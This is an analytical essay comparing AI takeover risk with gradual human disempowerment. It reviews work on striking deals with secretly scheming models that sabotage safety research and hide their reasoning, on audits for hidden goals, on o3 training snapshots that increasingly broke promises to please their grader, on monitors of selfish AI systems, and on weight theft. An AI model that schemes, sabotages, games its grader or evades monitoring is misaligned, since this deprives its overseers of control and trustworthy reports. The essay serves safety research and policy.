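Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes how such a deal might work. In its scenario, a company's best programming model is secretly misaligned but too weak to take over, so it mostly does its job and quietly sabotages safety research when it can. The company will soon replace it with a stronger model, which may well have different goals. The first model therefore has little chance of achieving its own goals, and a modest offer could be worth accepting.

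In return, the model would stop the sabotage, show how it hides its reasoning, and point out security flaws it has found. It could also reveal any signals its copies use to coordinate. The company would pay by donating to a foundation, whose trustees would spend the money on the model's goals as long as this did no harm.

How much a model would have to be offered depends partly on how much it values a small but certain gain. Suppose an attempted takeover has a 50% chance of winning everything and otherwise wins nothing. A model that values resources in proportion to their amount would want at least half of everything to give up the attempt. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* points out that a risk-averse model would settle for much less. If it valued resources in proportion to the square root of their amount, for instance, a quarter would be enough. With a 1% chance of success, the first model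 would want 1% of everything and the second only 0.01%. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* thinks the case for offering deals is extremely strong because some misaligned systems might accept a tiny share of future resources.

But the model has good reasons to doubt the offer. It cannot sue, and developers control much of what it learns, as Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* emphasizes. Some developers train models on invented facts, so the offer might be a test. The foundation helps because the model then relies more on the foundation's trustees than on the company. Redwood Research also suggests that companies spend money in advance on legal arrangements for paying AI systems, protect the privacy of what a model reveals while negotiating, and build a record of keeping small promises.

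Developers have the opposite problem, since a harmless model might say that it is misaligned after reading about the payments. Redwood Research would probably pay only models that really were scheming and could help. It expects to keep most of the money in escrow until much better tools can show whether the model kept its side of the deal. Escrow also gives the model a stake in humans remaining in control, because otherwise it might never receive the money. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* instead favors deals that people can complete and verify soon, so that the model doesn't have to rely on promises about the distant future.

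### How AI ownership could add up

General property rights would have much larger effects, because every AI system with a job could earn and save. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of all wealth and people with 99%. Both earn 30% a year on their investments. AI systems reinvest all of it, while people spend two-thirds, so human wealth grows by 10% a year.

| Year | AI systems' share of wealth | Human wealth compared with the start |
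|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 | 5% | 2.6 times |
| 20 | 22% | 6.7 times |
| 30 | 60% | 17 times |
| 40 | 89% | 45 times |

In this example, people get richer every year, and nobody steals from them or breaks a contract. Yet after 40 years they control only about a ninth of all wealth, because they spend more of their returns than AI systems do. Hiring AI advisers to invest their money would not help, since they already earn the same rate of return as AI systems.

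AI systems that cared about people might give away some of their wealth, but doing so would put them at a competitive disadvantage. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models AI systems that grow in proportion to the resources they keep, so systems that give less to humans grow faster. In this model, if even one system with resources is insufficiently aligned, the human share falls to a baseline level or below.

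Monitoring can prevent this if selfish systems lose more to penalties, on average, than generous systems give away. Suppose generous systems give humans 10% of their resources. If monitors catch a selfish system 20% of the time and confiscate 40% of what it has, it loses 8% on average and still grows faster than the generous ones. Monitors drawn from the AI population also become less reliable as selfish systems spread among them.

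### Would AI systems keep what they earn?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson doubts that AI systems would earn enough to save much. Companies can quickly make more chips and run more AI workers on them. Competition between these workers could push their wages down until they earned only enough to rent the computers they run on. A commenter objected that corporations face competition too, yet some make profits and use them to build lasting advantages. Davidson accepted that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to subsistence, but thought they might come close.

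If he is right, trade would also do less to prevent takeover. An AI system that only covers its costs gains almost nothing from trade, so it has little to lose by attacking. Trade makes peace worthwhile for AI systems by giving them a surplus, which they could also save and reinvest.

Limits on copying have a similar drawback. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems a right to reproduce, because unsupervised copies could soon outnumber people. But with fewer AI workers, each could charge more and save more.

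Davidson also argues that governments could easily tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people. In the example above, a 50% tax would cut the AI share after 30 years from 60% to about 4%, even if people spent all the revenue. But if the tax also took half of what an AI system gained from each deal, the system would need 3,334 rounds of trade instead of 1,667 to make up for not attacking.

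### Keeping ownership in human hands

Kulveit and colleagues propose limits on AI ownership and market participation. These limits would directly stop the compounding and would prevent a misaligned system from openly buying data centers or weapons. But they would also rule out most of the trade that Salib and Goldstein rely on.

A ban might also make AI wealth harder to see. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", corporations run by AI systems, and argues that without them misaligned systems would gather resources in less visible ways. Courts could confiscate an A-corp's assets and dissolve it if its AI system proved misaligned. But a deceptive system might behave well until it was rich enough to resist the court.

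Competition should put less pressure on a ban on AI ownership than on human oversight, because people can own a company without slowing down its AI systems. Davidson would want a human to ultimately own any company run by AI systems, unless there were strong evidence that those systems were deeply aligned.

But ownership can become a formality. One of the paper's authors gave the example of the British tax authority, which collects revenue in the King's name although he now has little say over it. Shareholders might similarly have little say over a company that only AI systems understand. Banning AI systems from owning property would therefore not guarantee that people decide what the economy produces, even though the profits would legally belong to them.

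Douglas discussed with a critic of the paper which features of today's world protect people from complete disempowerment. He expected limits on AI rights to be the most important and the first to start breaking down. For example, someone who has spent ten years with an AI companion may think it should be able to own things, and a company may prefer to put assets in an AI system's name if that lowers its taxes.

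Rights would be difficult to withdraw once AI systems were part of everyday life. Salib and Goldstein recognize this problem, but expect people to unite against AI rights if an AI system did something terrifying, such as attempting a takeover. That is plausible, but the slow accumulation shown in the table might never involve such an event.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that existing law would let people shut down a dangerous AI system even if it had rights. This could help stop a takeover, but it would do less to prevent gradual disempowerment because it gives nobody a reason to shut down a system that pays its bills and becomes rich.

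### Would a wealthy AI civilization be bad?

Some people would not want to prevent this accumulation. In an online discussion of the gradual disempowerment paper, one participant argued that a flourishing AI civilization could be worth having even if humans had less relative power. The AI systems might have interests that matter morally, and people could live well on what they owned, as retirees do. The participant compared AI systems to children, whom most people want to grow up and pursue their own goals, as long as they do so peacefully and lawfully.

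Another participant asked how the law would protect people from a superintelligence, since chimpanzees and dolphins could never have made a law that kept humans out of their habitats. A third expected AI systems to own all the capital eventually if they managed it better than people. The favorable view therefore depends on AI systems mattering morally and continuing to respect human property long after people can no longer defend it. Anyone who accepts both assumptions should worry much less about AI ownership, but would still have reason to prevent a violent takeover.

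### Payments that do not accumulate

A government could let AI systems own property but cap the amount, which could give them a reason to cooperate without letting them build up much wealth. The cap would have to cover all of a system's copies together, since a limit of $1 million per copy would allow 10,000 copies to hold $10 billion. A cap would do less to prevent an attack by a system that always wanted more, because the system would gain nothing from further trade after reaching the limit.

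Payments could instead expire. An AI system might earn computing time that it had to use within a month, for any harmless purpose. It would still benefit from every deal but could not save the proceeds. The trading relationship itself should continue, because in a final round neither side has future deals to protect. But an AI system that cared mainly about the distant future would value these payments less and might still prefer to attack.

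Escrow suits the early deals that Redwood Research describes, because the AI system cannot use the money while people are still checking its behavior. But the money would probably be invested in the meantime and grow. A fund that began with a millionth of all wealth and grew at the AI systems' rate in the example would hold about 0.015% after 30 years, which is little to pay for help in preventing a takeover. Ten thousand such funds would grow from 1% of all wealth to 60%, so developers would need to limit the total as well as each deal.

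## Measures aimed at only one of the risks

Even if governments slowed AI development, signed a treaty and kept people in oversight roles, developers would still not know how to tell whether a model had a hidden goal. Governments would also still have little reason to listen to citizens whose work they no longer needed.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) explains why the remaining measures differ so much between the two risks. Measures against a sudden loss of control mostly apply upstream, while developers are building a model. For instance, developers could halt work when models get close to dangerous levels of automated research. Upstream measures are harder to use against a gradual loss of control, because the hazard is AI that does many jobs well, which is what customers want. Most measures against this risk have to apply downstream,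 in how society adopts AI and provides for people.

### Finding hidden goals and protecting weights

An alignment audit is a systematic search for hidden objectives in a model that seems to behave well. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well audits work. They gave each of 56 versions of an open model one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained it not to admit the behavior. An AI investigator then questioned each version and made ten guesses about what was wrong. When the investigator could use only ordinary conversation, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs.

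The best tool raised this to 58%. It used another model to write many opening passages, which the model being audited then continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. Interpretability tools, which read a model's internal workings, helped less. On the versions that were easiest to audit, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into patterns that people can label, helped little on any version.

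A developer could probably do better today, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. But Sheshadri and colleagues knew that every version had something to find. A developer checking a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and a very capable model might hide a goal better than these versions did. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) proposes training models to report their own objectives, which auditors could combine with other tools. This would help most if models that learned to be honest about known objectives were also honest about objectives nobody suspects.

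Ordinary training may give a model goals that its developers don't want. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and an automated grader scores the results. The model can earn high scores by doing what its developers intend or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Its behavior looks the same either way as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell these apart. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents claiming that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents claiming the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise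 to a supervisor and finishing a coding task.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot mostly sided with the grader in both cases, even against OpenAI's leadership. This is good evidence that this kind of training can make a model increasingly responsive to whoever scores it, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Such a model could also do well in an alignment audit if it recognized the audit as another test. The results don't show how often the released o3 broke promises, because the snapshots had no safety training.

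Fixing a model's tendency to please its grader would help a little with gradual disempowerment. Suppose a benefits office scores its AI by how many claims it closes each day. A model with this tendency might close difficult claims without resolving them, while an aligned model would warn the managers that the score was misleading. But if the managers only want claims closed, an aligned model will close them too.

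Protecting model weights has even less to do with gradual disempowerment. Security researchers rate this protection on a five-level scale from a 2024 RAND report. A level 3 system can probably stop cybercrime gangs and disloyal employees, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). That paper proposes a method that would help developers move toward level 4 by making it take days or years, rather than minutes or hours, to smuggle weights out unnoticed. A level 5 system could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers, according to Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a level 5 design that relies partly on hardware that lets data flow in only one direction.

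The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that some developers have committed to protecting weights against criminals and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. It also says that there were no confirmed public cases of weight theft as of December 2025.

Better security might even speed up the replacement of people in national security work. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that stronger protection for model weights could allow governments to use AI in highly sensitive parts of that work. Armies and intelligence agencies would then need fewer staff, and their staff are among the few people who can refuse a government's most dangerous orders.

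### If every AI system did what it was told

If auditors found every hidden goal, nobody stole a model, and developers achieved single-single alignment, misaligned AI would have almost no chance of seizing control. Greenblatt thinks this would also remove most of the danger of total human disempowerment, but Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems is not enough.

Greenblatt accepts that most people might end up powerless, and that humanity would be in trouble if developers aligned every AI system with something like a nonprofit's mission instead of with people. The disagreement is about whether aligned AI systems would leave any humans in control of the institutions that use them.

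Greenblatt thinks owners and officials are too savvy and self-interested to put an AI in charge without making it answer to them. If a few organizations did put an unaccountable AI in charge, he thinks everyone else could use the courts to stop them.

One of the paper's authors replies that even today, leaders have less control over institutions than this assumes. A chief executive earns money and status partly by doing what makes the company grow, and may lose the job by stopping. Most AI is also developed and used by companies and governments rather than individuals. An AI system aligned with a company might therefore pursue what the company rewards, even if nobody who works there would choose it.

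The author imagines asking an aligned AI for advice in such a world. The AI confirms that people are losing control and says the only remedy is massive reform of the government. It then declines to help, because the government's AI systems supervise it and would treat the advice as an attempt to destabilize the state.

Greenblatt has the stronger case about *total* disempowerment. His argument requires only that some people keep control, and it would be surprising if every major shareholder, president and general lost it despite having excellent advice. However, the argument gives little reassurance to people who don't run or own anything.

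The advice might also be worse than Greenblatt expects. Companies have stronger reasons to build AI that is good at programming and sales than AI that is good at redesigning governments. So for some years, an aligned system might be excellent at engineering but mediocre at giving political advice.

Alignment research is only a partial remedy for gradual disempowerment. It makes it more likely that somebody can change course, but gives that person no new reason to do so for everyone else's benefit. Providing that reason would require aligning whole institutions, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a compelling picture of what success would look like.

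### Measuring human influence

Gradual disempowerment is hard to manage partly because nobody knows how far it has gone. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers' share of US GDP has stayed around 60% for over a century, so a large and lasting fall would be evidence of disempowerment. They also propose several new indicators.

| Indicator | What a change could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
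| AI's share of GDP, separate from labor and capital | Income is moving from people's work to AI | It can fall when AI gets cheaper, even if AI does more work |
| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Directors are losing practical control | Directors who approve every AI proposal may still count as the decision-makers |
| Share of popular culture made mainly by people | People are losing their role in shaping ideas | Human artists may be working to suit AI recommendation systems |
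| Complexity of legislation | People can no longer understand the law | People can write complicated laws, and AI can write simple ones |

Falling prices could make AI's share of GDP very misleading. Suppose AI does a tenth of a country's work for $100 billion a year. If AI then does three times as much work at a tenth of the price per task, spending on it falls to $30 billion. AI's measured share of the economy would shrink while people became much less necessary. Statisticians would need to track how much work AI does as well as how much is spent on it.

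It is also unclear what level of any indicator should cause alarm, which Kulveit and colleagues treat as an open research question. But even a rough indicator would be useful if governments decided in advance how to respond to it. For example, they could issue fewer permits for AI chips if workers' share of income fell below 50%. A treaty that slowed AI development could use the same threshold as a condition for lifting its limits.

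Some indicators would also help against takeover. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI systems spend without supervision and how far governments rely on AI for security and policymaking. These figures would show how much a misaligned system could seize, but not whether any system was planning to do so.

### Evidence from chatbot conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the first large-scale attempt to measure disempowerment in everyday AI use. It covers 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and the other two authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper.

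The study defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgments that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values. Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mainly measured the *potential* for each kind of distortion. AI models screened the conversations and rated this potential in the relevant ones from "none" to "severe". A conversation in which Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot would count as severe.

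Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgments or actions was less common, but still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as users regretting messages that Claude had written for them. They found these signs in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs, 0.018% for actions, and none for value judgments. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

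The risk depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Training models to earn good ratings might therefore make this problem worse, just as o3's training made it more responsive to its grader. Research on training models without teaching them to seek approval could help with both problems.

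Relying too much on a chatbot is very different from humanity losing control of its future. Someone who lets Claude write a message to their partner and later regrets it still has a job, savings and a vote. A clerk who has never used a chatbot can understand her situation perfectly and act on her own values, but lose her influence because her employer and government no longer need her.

Sharma and colleagues' definition also excludes many losses of skill, such as forgetting how to navigate by the stars because we have GPS. This is reasonable for individuals, but a country whose people had forgotten how to run its hospitals would find it very hard to take control back from AI.

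Sharma and colleagues suggest that individual reliance on AI could affect society because people who work with AI may outcompete those who work alone, even if the AI distorts their judgment. More and more important work would then express values that the people doing it don't really hold. This seems plausible for journalism and political speeches, but the study doesn't test it. Even if developers eliminated every harmful conversation in the sample, companies and governments would have just as much reason to replace people with AI.

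### Taxing AI without making people dependent

Kulveit and colleagues propose progressive taxes on revenue from AI, which governments would use to support people's incomes and subsidize human participation in key sectors. They also warn of a problem they call "shifted burdens". Redistribution can protect people from losing their income, but it makes them depend on a state that is ceasing to need them.

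In a hypothetical country, 10 million workers each earn $50,000 a year and pay $15,000 of it in tax, so the government collects $150 billion a year from them. If a tenth of the workers strike for a month, it loses about $1.25 billion.

Now suppose AI does all the work. AI companies pay $600 billion in tax, and the government gives each former worker $35,000 a year. People have as much to spend as before, and the government has $250 billion left for everything else. But if a tenth of the former workers protest for a month, the government loses no tax. It could save about $2.9 billion by withholding their payments for that month.

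Voters could still remove a government that did this, as long as elections remained free. But governments have had other reasons to share power besides elections. Kulveit and colleagues think South Korea and Taiwan became democracies partly because their autocratic governments had to invest in educating their people two generations earlier. The intelligence curse would remove the pressure to make that investment.

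The way governments distribute the money could reduce the danger. If citizens owned shares in AI companies directly, or if the constitution guaranteed the payments, a government would have to break the law to punish protesters by withholding their money. Limits on what AIs can own could help ensure that humans keep those shares.

Governments could also spend the tax revenue on keeping people employed in courts, hospitals and newsrooms. This would preserve skills and leave people able to notice and report abuses, but it would give them little bargaining power if AI could replace them as soon as they went on strike.

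An AI tax would do very little to prevent takeover, except by making AI somewhat less profitable. A large tax would also increase the dependence on AI that makes it hard to switch off. In the example, a shutdown would cost the government its revenue and 10 million people their income.

### Democratic reform and policy myopia

Redistribution makes people's welfare depend more on politics, so it matters more that politics works well. Kulveit and colleagues call for democratic processes that are faster, more representative and more robust. Faster lawmaking could also help against takeover. A legislature that can pass an emergency law within a week has a better chance of stopping a dangerous AI project than one that needs two years, although neither could respond to a takeover that lasted a few hours.

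Giving citizens more direct control over the state could also give more power over it to anyone who can shape public opinion, and AI may do much of the shaping. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues are unsure whether direct democracy would serve people better in the long term.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that governments will respond to visible crises at the expense of slow institutional repair. Each emergency takes money and experts away from prevention. As institutions get worse at making decisions, they hand more decisions to AI, and their skills decline further.

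Sahoo represents this with a simple formula:

capacity next year = capacity this year × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09u)

Here capacity means people's ability to question and change what AI recommends. D is the share of decisions that the institution delegates to AI, and u is 1 if people leave their capacity unused and 0 if they keep using it. An institution that always delegates half of its decisions would lose half of its capacity in about five years if its staff stopped using it, and in about 17 years if they kept using it.

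In Sahoo's simulation, institutions reach a point from which they can't recover after about 18 years. Formal channels for challenging AI decisions, or rules that direct attention to the most important problems, delay this to about 25 years. Protected budgets for prevention delay it to about 38 years.

These dates deserve very little weight because they depend on the rates in the formula, which are poorly supported. For example, one source for the 9% loss from disuse is the article *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which is about memory in individuals, not institutions. The general mechanism is much more believable, since governments often neglect prevention until something goes wrong.

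Gradual disempowerment has one highly visible symptom, mass unemployment, but the response to it could make the problem worse. A government facing millions of angry, unemployed voters would probably start paying them, because this is quick and popular. The payments would end the visible crisis and most of the pressure for further reform, but people would keep losing bargaining power.

Sahoo recommends constitutionally protected budgets for prevention, which governments could not spend on emergencies and could change only with a supermajority. He also wants people to make some important decisions through deliberately slow discussion, even if AI could make them more efficiently, because people lose the ability to govern when they stop practicing.

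A country could reconcile this with the call for faster democracy by using different procedures for different decisions. It could let its legislature restrict AI within days, as long as the restrictions expired unless renewed. It could also require a long public debate and a supermajority before giving an AI system lasting authority.

### How the two programs compete

The two programs need mostly different people, but they compete for staff time inside AI companies. Only Anthropic could give researchers access to the 1.5 million Claude conversations used in one study, and the Anthropic employees who worked on it could have spent that time looking for hidden goals instead. A philanthropist can't easily solve this by hiring more people outside the company, because outsiders usually lack the data.

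Funders should also consider who else would pay for each measure. According to *AI Security Priorities*, training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so developers have a commercial reason to protect its weights. They also have a reason to make models follow instructions, because customers want this. Developers therefore fund some of the work, but these incentives are probably too weak to produce level 5 security or to find a hidden goal that never causes problems for customers.

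By contrast, no company profits from measuring how much influence citizens have. A few million dollars could pay for several years of work on better indicators, which might be good value even for a funder who thinks takeover is the larger risk. Spending a billion dollars well on gradual disempowerment would be much harder, because taxes and constitutional reforms depend more on legislators than on research funding.

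Measures aimed at different risks may compete most strongly for political attention. After a frightening incident, such as the theft of a leading model, legislators would have good reason to fund security and audits immediately, and might pay for them by cutting a research program with no urgent results. A protected budget would prevent that only if the legislature had created it before the incident.

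One law could sometimes serve both programs. A government that required developers to publish the results of their alignment audits could also require them to report how often customers let AI systems act without human approval. The audits would help regulators find dangerous models, and the reports would show where people were giving up control.
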